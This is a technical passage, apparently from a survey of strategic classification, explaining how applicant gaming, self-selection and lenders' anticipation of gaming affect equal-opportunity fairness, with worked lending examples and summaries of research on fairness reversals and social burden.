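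Without any assumption about the rejected applicants, the lender can calculate only a range for each group's TPR. It turns down 1,000 applicants in group A and 1,242 in group B. If none of them would have repaid, both TPRs are 100%. If all of them would have, the TPRs are 46% for group A and 36% for group B. These ranges overlap, so either group could have the higher TPR. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) calls this partial identification and warns that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes can mislead people checking whether an institution complies with the rules.

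The old records may have the same defect. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, studied a lender that equalises the TPRs among people who got loans in the past and then applies its rule to everyone. If earlier lenders were harsher on group B, the members who got loans had unusually high scores, and a threshold based on them is too high for the rest of the group. Kallus and Zhou call the remaining TPR gap "residual unfairness". In their simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, the disadvantaged group's threshold was too high at every setting they tried.

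Suppose earlier lenders in the running example accepted anyone above 40 in group A but only those above 50 in group B. To get a TPR of 50% on the records of those accepted applicants, the naive lender would set thresholds of about 60.3 for A and 56.7 for B. The actual rates among all qualified applicants would be 49% and 25%, a gap of 24 percentage points before anyone games. If group A can add 10 points to their scores and group B can add 5, the rates become 83% and 43%.

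Auditing equal opportunity takes more data than auditing demographic parity, even when all the outcomes are known, because only qualified people count towards it. For one model that satisfied equal opportunity, *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) found that an auditing method needed 2,711 queries on average when the auditor could see only the model's decisions, and 1,060 when the auditor could also see its scores. These audits used a fixed data set, so an institution that wanted to measure true-positive rates after applicants had responded to the rule would have to collect new cases.

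### People who decide not to apply

The TPR is normally measured only among people who apply, and a published rule can change who applies. Suppose applying takes some effort, and everyone knows both the rule and their own score. Nobody who expects a rejection would apply. In the example, 841 qualified people from group A and 691 from group B would apply, and the lender would accept them all. An auditor with perfect information about every applicant would find a TPR of 100% in both groups, even though qualified people in group B would be no more likely to get a loan than before.

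People usually know less than that. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) models job candidates who can't tell whether they will pass an employer's screening. Those who pass must go through a costly trial period, and the employer keeps only the qualified ones. The employer publishes each group's precision, which is the share of those passing the screening who are qualified. Candidates apply if their group's precision is at least the cost of the trial, measured as a fraction of the job's value. If the trial costs 70% of the job's value, a group applies only if its precision is at least 70%.

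An employer in this model could satisfy equal opportunity by passing everyone. The TPR would be 100% in every group, and precision would equal the share of qualified people. If that share were 60% in group A and 30% in group B, and a trial cost 0.5, everyone in group A would apply and nobody in group B would. Horowitz and colleagues describe this as an "appearance of equal opportunity" that in effect discriminates against groups with fewer qualified members. They therefore also measure the share of qualified people who never apply.

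The experiments combined real data with simulated decisions about whether to apply. In one data set with four racial groups, when the trial cost 0.7, an average of three groups applied to an employer that ignored self-selection. At 0.8, usually none did. An employer that took self-selection into account could raise its accuracy among applicants from 85.2% to 91.1% at the lower cost, but only about one of the four groups still applied. Real candidates probably don't all follow a published average for their group, so these all-or-nothing responses are likely to overstate the effect.

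Gaming could make self-selection worse, because it lowers precision. In the running example, 60% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified. Before gaming, precision is 97% in group A and 90% in group B. After group A adds 10 points and group B adds 5, it falls to 89% and 82%. If the trial costs 0.85 and candidates see figures from a year in which people gamed, group A will keep applying and group B will stop, even though gaming had raised the TPR of both groups. An audit of the next year's applicants could not compare the groups' TPRs, because nobody from group B would have applied.

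## When a fairness constraint leaves groups further apart than no constraint

A fair rule may still be better than the alternative even if gaming makes its true-positive rates unequal. Applicants would also have gamed whatever rule the lender used without the constraint, so the two rules should be compared after gaming. In a 2023 paper, Estornell and colleagues showed that a classifier trained to treat groups equally can end up with a wider gap between them after gaming than one trained only for accuracy, which they call a fairness reversal.

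Their definition uses U for the gap between the groups in whichever rate the institution wants to equalise: the TPR, the FPR or the share accepted. The conventional classifier makes as few mistakes as possible. The fair classifier maximises

(1 − α) × accuracy − α × U,

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. On honest data, the fair classifier has the smaller gap. A reversal occurs at a given gaming budget if its gap is at least as large as the conventional classifier's once people have responded to each of them. Everyone has the same budget and faces the same costs. In the main analysis, neither classifier uses group membership to make decisions, although the fair one uses it in training, so each applies a single rule to everybody.

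The definition counts ties, so any two classifiers that each accept somebody meet it when the budget is large enough for everyone to get in, because both gaps are then zero. The 2021 preprint leaves these cases out. A reversal matters only when the fair classifier's gap is strictly larger.

### Accepting more people or fewer

An institution can narrow a gap by accepting more people from the disadvantaged group, which Estornell and colleagues call inclusiveness, or rejecting more from the advantaged group, which they call selectivity. Many classifiers do some of both. In the experiments, reversals became more common as selectivity outweighed inclusiveness.

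A single threshold for everyone can only be lowered or raised. In the earlier example, qualified applicants' honest scores average 60 in group A and 50 in group B, with a standard deviation of 10. A common threshold of 60 gives TPRs of 50% and 15.9%, a gap of 34.1 points. Raising the threshold to 70 cuts the gap to 13.6 points, with TPRs of 15.9% and 2.3%. Lowering it to 40 gives the same 13.6-point gap, but with TPRs of 97.7% and 84.1%.

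Now let everyone game equally well. The table gives the TPR gap in percentage points.

| Points everyone can add | Threshold of 60 | Threshold of 70 | Threshold of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.1 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| 5 | 38.3 | 24.2 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 34.1 | 34.1 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 24.2 | 38.3 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 13.6 | 34.1 | 0.1 |
| 30 | 2.1 | 13.6 | 0.0 |

Once applicants can add more than 10 points to their scores, the "fair" threshold of 70 produces a wider gap between the groups than the threshold of 60 it replaced. When everyone can add 15 points, only 30.9% of group B's qualified applicants get a loan under the threshold of 70, compared with 69.1% under the threshold of 60. The threshold of 40 produces a smaller gap than the threshold of 60 at every level of gaming.

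The higher threshold was a doubtful kind of fairness even before applicants gamed it. A qualified applicant in group A is about three times as likely to get a loan as one in group B at a threshold of 60, and seven times as likely at 70. The gap looks smaller at 70 only because it is measured in percentage points and few people in either group get loans.

### Why the stricter rule has the wider gap

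Estornell and colleagues prove that, when a rule uses a single score, a fair rule with a higher threshold than the conventional one always suffers a reversal at some budget. The proof assumes that larger changes cost more. It goes as follows:

1. Gaming lowers the effective threshold. A rule's gap after gaming is therefore the gap that this lower threshold would produce on honest scores.
2. The same budget lowers both effective thresholds but never reverses their order, because anyone who can reach the higher threshold can also reach the lower one.
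3. When a rule's effective threshold gets to the bottom of the scale, the rule accepts everyone and its gap is zero. The conventional rule starts lower, so it gets there first.
4. Just before that, the conventional rule's gap is above zero and falling. The stricter rule reaches the same effective thresholds only at larger budgets. At some budget, it therefore still has a gap that the conventional rule has already reduced or closed.

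In the table, the gaps for the threshold of 70 are the same as those for the threshold of 60, but they appear after 10 more points of gaming.

Among qualified applicants, 34% of group A but only 14% of group B have honest scores between 60 and 70. Raising the threshold excludes all of them, which narrows the gap. But they are also nearest to the new threshold, so they can game their way back in most easily, and the old gap returns when they do.

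This proof leaves open the possibility that the reversal is tiny and happens only at a budget that lets nearly everyone in. The 2021 preprint has a stronger result for cases where the gap has a single peak, meaning that it rises steadily and then falls steadily as the threshold goes up. In the example the peak is at 55. If the fair threshold is higher than the conventional one, it must lie above the peak, because otherwise the fair rule would have had the wider gap to begin with. Gaming lowers the fair rule's effective threshold towards the peak, so its gap grows. By the time that threshold reaches the peak, the conventional rule's effective threshold is already below it, where the gap is smaller. From then on the fair rule can never again have the smaller gap, however large the budget.

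If the error rate also has a single low point, a reversal never occurs when the fair rule has a lower threshold than the most accurate rule. The fair threshold must then lie below the peak, where gaming can only shrink the gap, because if it lay between the peak and the most accurate threshold, raising it would reduce both the errors and the gap. Under these conditions, a reversal occurs if and only if the fair rule is stricter than the most accurate one.

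The 2023 paper extends the main theorem to rules with many features. It covers costs that rise with the size of a change, and costs that rise with how much a change improves a person's apparent chance of being qualified. Here, a fair classifier is "more selective" only if the conventional classifier also accepts everyone it accepts. Anyone who can game their way past the fair classifier can then get past the conventional one too, so the fair classifier again takes longer to start accepting everyone. Real classifiers rarely fit this definition exactly, since most fair ones accept at least a few people the conventional one rejects.

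### What makes a fair rule stricter

A lender with a threshold of 60 could reduce the gap to 13.6 points by moving the threshold to either 70 or 40, and would normally choose whichever cost it less. Suppose each group has 100 good payers and 100 defaulters, with the defaulters' scores averaging 40 in group A and 30 in group B, as before. A threshold of 60 is then best for a lender that loses about 11 times as much from a default as from turning away a good payer.

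If this lender moves to 70, it rejects 48 more good payers and avoids about 2 defaults, a net cost equivalent to losing 23 good payers. If it moves to 40, it accepts 116 more good payers but also 63 more defaulters, a net cost equivalent to losing about 580 good payers. Both moves satisfy the same limit on the gap, but gaming undoes the move to 70, which is the cheaper one.

Small changes to the threshold can also lead to a stricter rule. Raising the threshold slightly narrows the TPR gap if group A is overrepresented among the qualified people just above it, because those people lose their loans. In the example, this is true at any threshold above 55. The groups have equal numbers of qualified applicants, but 62% of the qualified applicants who score 60 belong to group A. The preprint proves that, when the error rate and the gap behave as described above, such overrepresentation leads to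 a stricter rule for some range of weights on fairness.

The risk of a reversal also depends on α, the weight given to fairness in training. For equal acceptance rates, Estornell and colleagues show that the fair classifier is strictly more selective only if α is above zero and no higher than a certain limit. In some populations no α meets this condition, so their theorem doesn't guarantee a reversal. When α is large, fairness dominates the training objective and reversals are unlikely. Reversals are therefore most likely under a moderate constraint, which an institution would choose if it wanted more fairness without giving up much accuracy. In the experiments, reversals were more frequent and larger at intermediate weights.

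### Simulated gaming on real data

Estornell and colleagues used five standard data sets: Adult (income), Law School (whether students pass the bar exam), Student (school mathematics grades), Credit (creditworthiness), and Community Crime (crime rates in whole communities). The groups were men and women in Adult, people over 25 and younger people in Credit, and racial groups in the other three.

The experiments used four types of model: logistic regression, support vector machines, neural networks and gradient-boosted trees. They also used three fairness methods: the reductions method and GerryFair, which both build the constraint into training, and EqOdds, which is a post-processing method. A program then searched for changes that would get each person accepted within their budget, altering only features that people could plausibly change.

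Reversals didn't occur in every combination, but they were common, and some persisted over a wide range of budgets. To explain them, Estornell and colleagues trained classifiers on just two features and compared the share of each group accepted before any gaming.

| Data set | Advantaged group, conventional → fair | Disadvantaged group, conventional → fair | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Men: 63% → 42% | Women: 45% → 39% | 18 → 3 |
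| Community Crime | White: 84% → 62% | Non-white: 26% → 23% | 58 → 39 |
| Law School | White: 64% → 62% | Non-white: 35% → 51% | 29 → 11 |

In Adult and Community Crime, the fair classifier narrowed the gap by accepting fewer people from both groups, and this pattern led to reversals. In Law School, it narrowed the gap mainly by accepting more non-white students, and it stayed fairer than the conventional classifier over a wide range of budgets. The paper's text describes both groups' rates as rising in Law School, but its figures show the white rate falling slightly. These are acceptance rates, not TPRs, so they illustrate selectivity but don't show what happened to equal opportunity. Other experiments in the paper measured TPR gaps.

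Law School data can still produce reversals. In the 2021 preprint, Estornell and colleagues trained on all the features with a natural order, such as grades and test scores, and found reversals common in both Law School and Community Crime, whichever fairness measure, model or training method they used. The outcome therefore depends on how the classifier narrows the gap, and an institution can't assume its own classifier is safe because another was safe on similar data.

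The preprint also tested rules that use one feature at a time, such as a student's score on the law school admission test. In 30 of 36 combinations of feature, data set and fairness measure, the fair threshold was higher than the conventional one. The exceptions included cases where the feature showed almost no gap at any threshold and cases where the fair rule accepted everyone.

Among rules with many features, the clearest exception came from the COMPAS data on reoffending. Estornell and colleagues call reversals there "quite infrequent" in the preprint's main text but report none in its supplement. They suspect this is because the features that predict reoffending are less closely tied to race than those that predict bar passage or community crime. The people who gain from gaming would then be more typical of the whole population and wouldn't come mainly from the advantaged group. If this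 explanation is right, reversals are most likely when the same features predict both the outcome and the group.

The theory also fits the experiments only loosely when there are many features. One of the preprint's theorems, on linear classifiers, requires the fair and conventional classifiers to weight every feature in the same direction. Five of the nine linear models in the experiments approximately met this condition.

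### When the fair rule becomes the more accurate one

Gaming only turns rejections into acceptances. Some of those acceptances correct a mistake, but as gaming spreads, more and more of them go to people who will default. A stricter rule has the compensating advantage of letting in fewer of these people. Estornell and colleagues prove that, under the same conditions as the fairness theorem for a single score, there is also a budget at which the fair classifier is more accurate than the conventional one. They call this an accuracy reversal.

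With a single score, the conventional threshold is the most accurate one if applicants are honest. At some gaming budget, applicants lower the fair rule's effective threshold to exactly that point. The fair rule then makes the decisions the conventional rule would have made without gaming, while the conventional rule's effective threshold has fallen lower and become less accurate.

In the example, this happens when everyone can add 10 points. A published threshold of 70 then works like a threshold of 60 on honest scores. It produces the losses the lender originally thought were the lowest possible and the 34.1-point gap the constraint was supposed to reduce.

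The fair rule can start to save the lender money before it starts to widen the gap between groups. If a default still costs 11 times as much as a lost good payer, the fair threshold of 70 becomes cheaper than the conventional threshold of 60 once applicants can add about 4 points to their scores, but its gap becomes wider only after 10. Between those levels, the fair rule is better for the lender and has the smaller gap. Beyond 10 points, it still makes the lender more money but has the wider gap.

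In the preprint's experiments, every fairness reversal came with an accuracy reversal. A lender that judged its fair classifier by its losses might therefore find them lower than with the conventional classifier and have no reason to suspect that the fair classifier was less fair.

### Applicants who misreport their group

The preprint assumes that nobody can lie about their group. In the 2023 paper, Estornell and colleagues dropped this assumption when they tested EqOdds, which needs a person's group to make a decision. The simulated applicants could change their recorded group like any other feature, but the researchers still measured fairness by true group membership.

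The data recorded the group as 0 or 1, and the cost of gaming was the straight-line distance between a person's real and reported features. Switching groups therefore cost exactly 1, and the gap in expected false-positive rates changed abruptly when the budget reached that level. Reversals were also more pronounced than for methods that ignore group membership. Because these tests measured false-positive rates, the size of the effect doesn't apply directly to equal opportunity.

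In the lender example, thresholds of 60 for group A and 50 for group B give both groups a true-positive rate (TPR) of 50%. Suppose the lender accepts applicants' own reports of their group, and everyone in group A who would benefit claims to belong to group B. The threshold is then effectively 50 for everyone, so the TPR rises to 84.1% in group A and stays at 50% in group B, a gap of 34.1 points. A common threshold of 60 with no fairness constraint would have produced the same gap.

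Nobody in this example has changed a score, and the lender was inclusive because it lowered group B's threshold. Inclusiveness protects a fair rule from ordinary gaming in the example with one threshold, but it doesn't protect separate thresholds from applicants who can choose which one applies to them. How easily they can do this depends on the trait. A lender can check age against an identity document, but may have little except the applicant's own answer for race.

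### How much gaming a reversal requires

The theorems don't establish whether the budget that causes a reversal is realistic. In the example, applicants have to add more than 10 points, or one standard deviation, to their scores. On a 100-point scale, the credit-score tactics that Alhanouti and Naghizadeh cite would add an average of 8 points at most. That is not quite enough, though a smaller gain would be needed if scores were less spread out.

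The share of applicants who game matters even more. Suppose gaming adds 15 points, but only a share p of applicants do it, in both groups and at every score. The gap is then 34.1(1 − p) + 24.2p for the threshold of 60 and 13.6(1 − p) + 38.3p for the threshold of 70. The threshold of 70 leaves the larger gap only when p is above about 59%. Whatever the size of the gain, the order doesn't reverse in this example unless about half of applicants game. If only about 1% did, as with hidden text in résumés, the threshold of 70 would keep nearly all of its advantage.

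The experiments assume that everyone knows the rule and makes the best change the search program can find, so they show which classifiers are vulnerable but not how often reversals happen at real institutions. The theorems assume that gaming is equally hard for both groups, unlike the model by Hu and colleagues, so they don't cover cases where one group can game more easily.

The link between strictness and reversal also depends on everyone facing the same rule. Suppose a lender can set separate thresholds, and it keeps group B's at 60 but raises group A's to 70. The lender has only become more selective, and both TPRs are now 15.9%. If everyone can then add 15 points to their score, both rates rise to 69.1% and the gap stays at zero, whereas a common threshold of 60 would leave a gap of 24.2 percentage points. The gap doesn't reverse because each group's threshold starts at the same distance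 from that group's average, and gaming effectively lowers both thresholds by the same amount. Unequal spreads could still open a gap, as they did earlier.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's simulations on American credit scores, which use separate thresholds for each group, suggest that a constraint can fail to equalize TPRs without pushing groups further apart. When people responded only by gaming, a naive lender that aimed for equal opportunity had a higher TPR for Black applicants, the group with the fewest qualified members, and lower TPRs for the other three groups than a naive lender with no constraint. These changes were in the intended directions, though the rates didn't end up equal.

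*Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) overstates the original result. It restates fairness reversal as a lemma but omits the condition that the fair classifier must be stricter. Without that condition, the lemma implies that any group-fairness constraint backfires when people game the classifier, which the Law School case contradicts. Lv and colleagues use the lemma to argue that institutions should not fully disclose their fairness constraints.

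Their own simulations are weak evidence for a reversal. They use the Adult dataset, data on credit card defaults and diabetes risk, and synthetic payment records, and mainly measure the gap in acceptance rates. The reported gap rose sharply over repeated rounds of gaming when applicants knew the constraint, but also when there was no constraint. The simulations mainly compare different levels of disclosure, which doesn't establish that the constrained classifier ended up less fair than an unconstrained one.

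Estornell and colleagues present their results more cautiously, as a warning against expecting a fairness guarantee to survive deployment, not as a criticism of fair learning itself. Before anyone games a group-blind classifier, the institution training it can check for the danger of a reversal by counting how many people the constraint newly accepts in group B and newly rejects in group A. However, Estornell and colleagues studied only classifiers designed without gaming in mind, and they leave open whether reversals would still occur if the designer had expected it.

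## What happens when the institution expects gaming

An institution that expects gaming can compensate by publishing a higher threshold. If applicants can add up to 10 points to their scores, a lender that wants an effective threshold of 60 publishes 70. Hardt and colleagues proved that an institution can recover nearly all its accuracy this way if the costs of gaming are separable and the same for everyone.

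If the cost of gaming differs between groups, a single higher threshold can't cancel both a 10-point gain in group A and a 5-point gain in group B. It also burdens honest applicants. A qualified applicant with a score of 65, who would have got a loan without doing anything, now has to raise their score by five points.

### One threshold for two groups

Hu and colleagues worked out how an institution that expects gaming behaves when gaming is easier for group A and everyone faces the same rule. In their model, a score between 0 and 1 shows exactly who is qualified. The institution knows how hard gaming is for each group and wants to minimize its total loss from mistakes.

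Suppose honest scores in both groups range evenly from 0 to 1, and everyone at 0.4 or above is qualified. Members of A can add up to 0.5 to their scores, and members of B up to 0.25. An institution that dealt only with group A would publish a threshold of 0.9, because a person at exactly 0.4 can just reach it and nobody below 0.4 can. For group B alone, the perfect threshold would be 0.65. In general, a group's perfect threshold is

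σ_g = c_g⁻¹(c_g(τ_g) + 1),

where τ_g is the score at which members of group g become qualified and moving from x to y costs them c_g(y) − c_g(x). The 1 is what acceptance is worth, so σ_g is the highest score that a barely qualified person would pay to reach.

With one threshold for both groups, the institution has no reason to set it below 0.65 or above 0.9, however it weighs each kind of mistake. Every qualified person already gets in at 0.65, so a lower threshold would only add unqualified people. No unqualified person gets in at 0.9, so a higher threshold would only exclude more qualified people.

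| Threshold | Effective threshold (A, B) | TPR (A, B) | FPR (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (naive) | 0, 0.15 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 62.5% |
| 0.65 | 0.15, 0.40 | 100%, 100% | 62.5%, 0% |
| 0.775 | 0.275, 0.525 | 100%, 79.2% | 31.3%, 0% |
| 0.90 | 0.40, 0.65 | 100%, 58.3% | 0%, 0% |

For any threshold in the sensible range, the effective threshold is at or below 0.4 for group A and at or above 0.4 for group B. The institution's only mistakes are therefore accepting unqualified people in group A and rejecting qualified people in group B. Hu and colleagues prove this for any costs that are at least as high for B as for A. The result also holds for rules with many features if costs are linear. Hu and colleagues let group B have a lower true cut-off than group A, which widens the sensible range without changing which kind of mistake occurs in each group.

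Within that range, equal opportunity holds only at the lenient end, where the institution accepts 62.5% of group A's unqualified applicants. The naive threshold also satisfies equal opportunity, so gaming alone doesn't violate it in this example. The groups' true-positive rates differ only when the institution raises its threshold above 0.65 to keep out unqualified applicants from group A.

The same thing can happen when the score is imperfect. Suppose qualified applicants average 60 and unqualified applicants average 40 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 10. The groups are the same size, half of each is qualified, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A lender that doesn't expect gaming would choose a threshold of 50. If applicants in A can then add 10 points and those in B can add 5, the TPRs are 97.7% and 93.3%, a gap of 4.4 points. A lender that expects this gaming would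 choose 57.5, which cuts its mistakes from 90 to 67 for every 400 applicants. But the TPRs fall to 89.4% and 77.3%, and the gap nearly triples to 12.1 points.

### What decides how strict the institution is

In the example with evenly spread scores, suppose each group has 1,000 applicants. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.9 excludes 250 unqualified people from group A, but also 250 qualified people from group B. The total number of mistakes is 250 at any threshold in that range, so an institution that weighs both kinds equally has no reason of its own to prefer the threshold that satisfies equal opportunity. A lender that loses 4.6 times as much from a default as from turning away someone who would repay would choose 0.9.

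Group sizes matter in the same way. If group A had 1,500 applicants and group B had 500, a threshold of 0.9 would avoid 375 mistakes in A and cause 125 in B. An institution that considered the two mistakes equally bad would choose the strict end only because B is smaller.

The shape of the gaming costs can also determine which end the institution chooses. Hu and colleagues consider equally large groups with evenly spread scores, equal costs for both mistakes, and gaming costs in A that are a fixed fraction of those in B. If each extra point costs more than the last (convex costs), the institution chooses the strict end. If each extra point costs less (concave costs), it chooses the lenient end. If every point costs the same, as in the example, it is indifferent.

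The institution's mistakes all lie between the two groups' effective thresholds. Under convex costs, points near the top of the scale are harder for everybody to gain, so a high threshold brings the two effective thresholds closer together. Suppose that moving from x to y costs 2(y² − x²) in group A and 4(y² − x²) in group B. The lenient end of the threshold range is then 0.64, where the institution accepts all 400 of A's unqualified applicants. The strict end is 0.81, where it rejects 240 of B's 600 qualified applicants. The strict threshold leads to fewer mistakes, but B's TPR is only 60%.

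Convex costs seem plausible for tests, since a student who already scores well probably finds it harder to gain another ten points. But nobody has measured the curvature for tests or credit scores, so the model can't predict which end a real institution would choose.

### Why helping group B to game can backfire

If gaming costs group B more, the institution could pay part of that cost, for instance by funding test preparation. Hu and colleagues show that this can leave applicants in both groups worse off, including those who receive the subsidy.

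In the main example, honest scores are again evenly spread and the groups are equally large. The true cut-off is 0.4 in group A and 0.3 in group B, and gaming costs are concave. Without a subsidy, the institution chooses the threshold at the lenient end, 0.398. It accepts every qualified applicant in both groups, so both TPRs are 100%. The only unqualified applicants it accepts are members of A with honest scores between 0.272 and 0.4.

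If the institution can offer a subsidy, it chooses to pay about 44% of group B's gaming costs and raises its threshold to 0.546, the strict end of its range. It then classifies everyone in group A correctly but rejects qualified members of B with honest scores between 0.3 and 0.348. Equal opportunity held before the subsidy, but now fails because B's true positive rate drops to 93% while A's is 100%.

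Those who still get in also spend more. A member of group B with an honest score of 0.4 spent nothing before the subsidy, but now has to spend 71% of what acceptance is worth, even with the institution's help. Qualified members of A whose honest scores are below the new threshold spend more too, and get no help. Unqualified members of A lose the places they used to win by gaming, which leaves the institution as the only party that gains.

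The subsidy changes the institution's choice because it lets more of B's qualified members reach a high threshold. A strict rule then causes fewer mistakes in group B, so the institution can use one to guard against gaming in group A.

Whether a subsidy helps depends on the institution's original threshold. In the earlier example, where A can add 0.5 and B can add 0.25, paying half of B's costs would let both groups add 0.5, and a threshold of 0.9 would then classify both groups perfectly. If the institution was already using 0.9, the subsidy raises B's TPR from 58.3% to 100%. If it was using 0.65 and moves to 0.9, the TPRs stay at 100%, but a member of B with an honest score of 0.5 now pays 80% of what acceptance is worth instead of 60%.

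In another of Hu and colleagues' examples, the institution and the average member of each group would be better off if nobody could game. The cost of gaming is linear, A can add 0.33 and B can add 0.25, and the true cut-offs are still 0.4 and 0.3. Without a subsidy, the institution picks the threshold at which it makes the same number of mistakes in each group.

| | Threshold | TPR (A, B) | FPR in A |
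|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can game | 0.35 | 100%, 93% | 12.5% |
| People game | 0.64 | 100%, 87% | 23% |
| People game and the institution pays 19% of B's costs | 0.73 | 100%, 82% | 0% |

Leaving aside the cost of any subsidy, the institution makes the fewest mistakes across the two groups combined in the first case. Both groups also do best on average when nobody can game, because the people who get in don't have to spend anything to do so. However, some unqualified members of A lose places they would have won by gaming.

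Hu and colleagues stress that subsidies don't always backfire as they do in these examples. An institution can avoid the problem by paying the subsidy without changing its decisions about who gets in.

### What qualified people pay to be accepted

Two groups can have equal true-positive rates while one of them pays far more to be accepted. Milli and colleagues measure this with the social burden, the average cost that a qualified person must pay to be accepted:

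burden = E[ min c(x, x′) | Y = 1 ],

where the minimum is over all the features x′ that the institution would accept. Someone who already meets the rule counts as zero. Someone who would give up because the price is too high still counts at the full price.

In the example with thresholds between 0.65 and 0.9, suppose acceptance is worth $500. At 0.65, both groups have a TPR of 100%, but the burden, which is the average amount qualified members pay, is $52 in group A and $104 in group B. This threshold would still pass an audit of equal opportunity. At 0.9, the burdens are $208 and $417. At the naive threshold of 0.4, qualified people pay nothing.

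Milli and colleagues prove that once people game the rule, an institution can become more accurate than it would be with its naive threshold only by increasing the burden. Their proof assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, so a naive institution accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified. After gaming, all of those people get in, along with some whose chances are below 50%. A lower threshold would only add more people who are probably unqualified, so the institution has to raise its threshold to become more accurate.

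A higher threshold never lowers anyone's cost of being accepted. If it changes the institution's accuracy, some people who could reach the old threshold can't reach the new one, so their cost has risen. Some of them are qualified, because in the model everyone has at least a small chance of being qualified. The average cost for qualified people therefore rises.

Accuracy is highest at the threshold that someone with exactly a 50% chance would find just barely worth reaching. A higher threshold adds to the burden and reduces accuracy. Milli and colleagues argue that the right choice will often lie between this threshold and the naive one. For example, an aid organisation after a disaster can't let false claims use up its supplies, but it also shouldn't make people in need go to great expense to prove their need. Milli and colleagues also suggest raising a threshold gradually, because applicants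 take time to learn how to game a new rule.

Institutions may overestimate how strict they need to be. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) compares the standard model, in which everyone responds perfectly, with models in which people respond imperfectly or some don't game at all. In its simulations, the best threshold and the social burden both fell as the share of people who never game rose. An institution that assumes perfect gaming when there is little would therefore set its threshold too high and burden qualified people unnecessarily.

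### Who bears the burden

The burden can differ between groups even if gaming costs everyone the same. In the earlier lender example, qualified applicants average 60 in group A and 50 in group B, with a standard deviation of 10. Each point costs 50 dollars in both groups, and everyone can add at most 10 points. The lender uses one threshold for both groups.

| Threshold | TPR after gaming (A, B) | Burden (A, B) | Difference in burden |
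|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (naive) | 84.1%, 50% | $199, $542 | $342 |
| 70 (anticipating) | 50%, 15.9% | $542, $1,004 | $463 |

The TPR gap is 34.1 points at both thresholds, so it doesn't reflect the extra 121 dollars that anticipation adds to the difference in burden. That difference grows because a higher threshold raises costs only for people who are below it. At 60, half of A's qualified applicants are below the threshold, compared with 84% of B's. Raising it by one point therefore adds about 25 dollars to the average burden in A and 42 dollars in B.

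Milli and colleagues prove that this difference, which they call the social gap, always grows with the threshold if two conditions hold. Qualified members of B must tend to look less qualified than those of A, and the cost of gaming must satisfy a technical condition, which it does whenever the cost per point is constant. Qualified people can look less qualified for reasons unrelated to merit. For instance, an employer might treat grammatical errors in an application as a sign of carelessness, but a careful non-native speaker may make them too.

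Raising the threshold also widens the social gap if qualified people in both groups have identical features but gaming costs κ times as much in group B. Each qualified person in B then faces κ times the cost of their counterpart in A, so the gap is (κ − 1) times A's burden, which increases with the threshold.

Milli and colleagues tested whether real scores fit the first case, using the American credit scores from 2003, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. On this scale, the usual threshold for a prime-rate loan is 58. Among borrowers who repaid, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers across the whole range. For every cost per point that Milli and colleagues tried, the social gap grew as the threshold rose. It grew faster when they assumed that each point cost black borrowers more, which they considered plausible because of the wage gap.

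The difference in scores is real, but the prices are assumptions, and the data include no observed gaming. The study therefore supports the direction of the effect but does not estimate its size in dollars.

The social burden can also overstate what people lose. In the table, group B's burden reaches 1,004 dollars for a loan worth 500, because it includes people who would give up rather than pay, and they can't actually lose more than 500 dollars. Milli and colleagues prefer this measure because it requires no assumption about who gives up. They acknowledge that if they counted people's actual gains and losses, group B would still never do better than group A, but the difference might not grow as the threshold rises.

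Milli and colleagues describe two ways a large social gap can do harm. Qualified people in group B may decide not to apply, or they may get in but start out behind, for example with more student debt. Neither harm would show up in the TPR among applicants.

### When each group has its own threshold

A lender permitted to set a different threshold for each group can adjust each threshold for that group's gaming. The groups' true-positive rates may still differ, because a lender that cares only about profit may respond to gaming very differently in the two groups. Zhang, Khalili and colleagues (2022) studied such a lender in *Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation*.

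Gaming works differently in their model. An applicant can pay a fixed price to imitate a qualified person, as a student might pay someone else to sit an exam, and then gets a random score from the distribution for qualified people. Qualified applicants gain nothing by this, so only unqualified ones do it. The price varies from person to person, and the lender knows only its distribution in each group.

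An unqualified person who imitates a qualified one raises their chance of acceptance from the FPR to the TPR. The benefit of gaming is therefore TPR − FPR. Suppose qualified people score 60 on average and unqualified people score 40, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. At a threshold of 50, gaming raises an unqualified person's chance of acceptance by 68 percentage points. It adds only 16 points at a threshold of 30, where most unqualified people are accepted without gaming, or at 70, where most qualified people are rejected.

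A lender that expects gaming can therefore discourage it by moving its threshold away from 50 in either direction. A small move barely increases the lender's losses from ordinary mistakes, because the naive threshold already minimizes them. If accepting everyone in the group would be profitable, the naive threshold is already below 50, and the lender does best to lower it further. If accepting everyone would lose money, the naive threshold is above 50, and the lender does best to raise it. When both kinds of mistake cost the same, accepting everyone is profitable if more than half of the group is qualified.

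The next table applies this to two groups with the same score distributions, where 70% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified. Mistakes cost the same, and the cost of gaming is spread evenly between zero and the full value of a loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Naive threshold | 45.8 | 54.2 |
| TPR | 92% | 72% |
| Share of unqualified people who game | 64% | 64% |
| Anticipating threshold | 38.5 | 68.1 |
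| TPR | 98% | 21% |
| Share of unqualified people who game | 43% | 21% |

When the lender anticipates gaming, both groups game less, but the TPR gap grows from 20 points to 78. Qualified members of B lose most of their loans because unqualified members of B might imitate them. Zhang and colleagues prove that the gap always widens when the two groups are on opposite sides of the dividing line and the group below it already had the lower TPR. They assume that the lender's losses from gaming rise ever faster as gaming becomes more rewarding, which holds for many common distributions of prices.

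They then applied the model to the 2003 credit scores. Repayment rates in the data were 80% for Asian, 76% for Caucasian, 57% for Hispanic and 34% for African-American borrowers. When both mistakes are weighted equally, only the African-American group is below the dividing line. The table shows how far each other group's TPR exceeded that of the African-American group.

| Group | Naive lender | Anticipating lender, same gaming costs | Anticipating lender, gaming cheaper for African-American borrowers |
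|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 0.136 | 0.355 | 0.556 |
| Hispanic | 0.034 | 0.292 | 0.493 |
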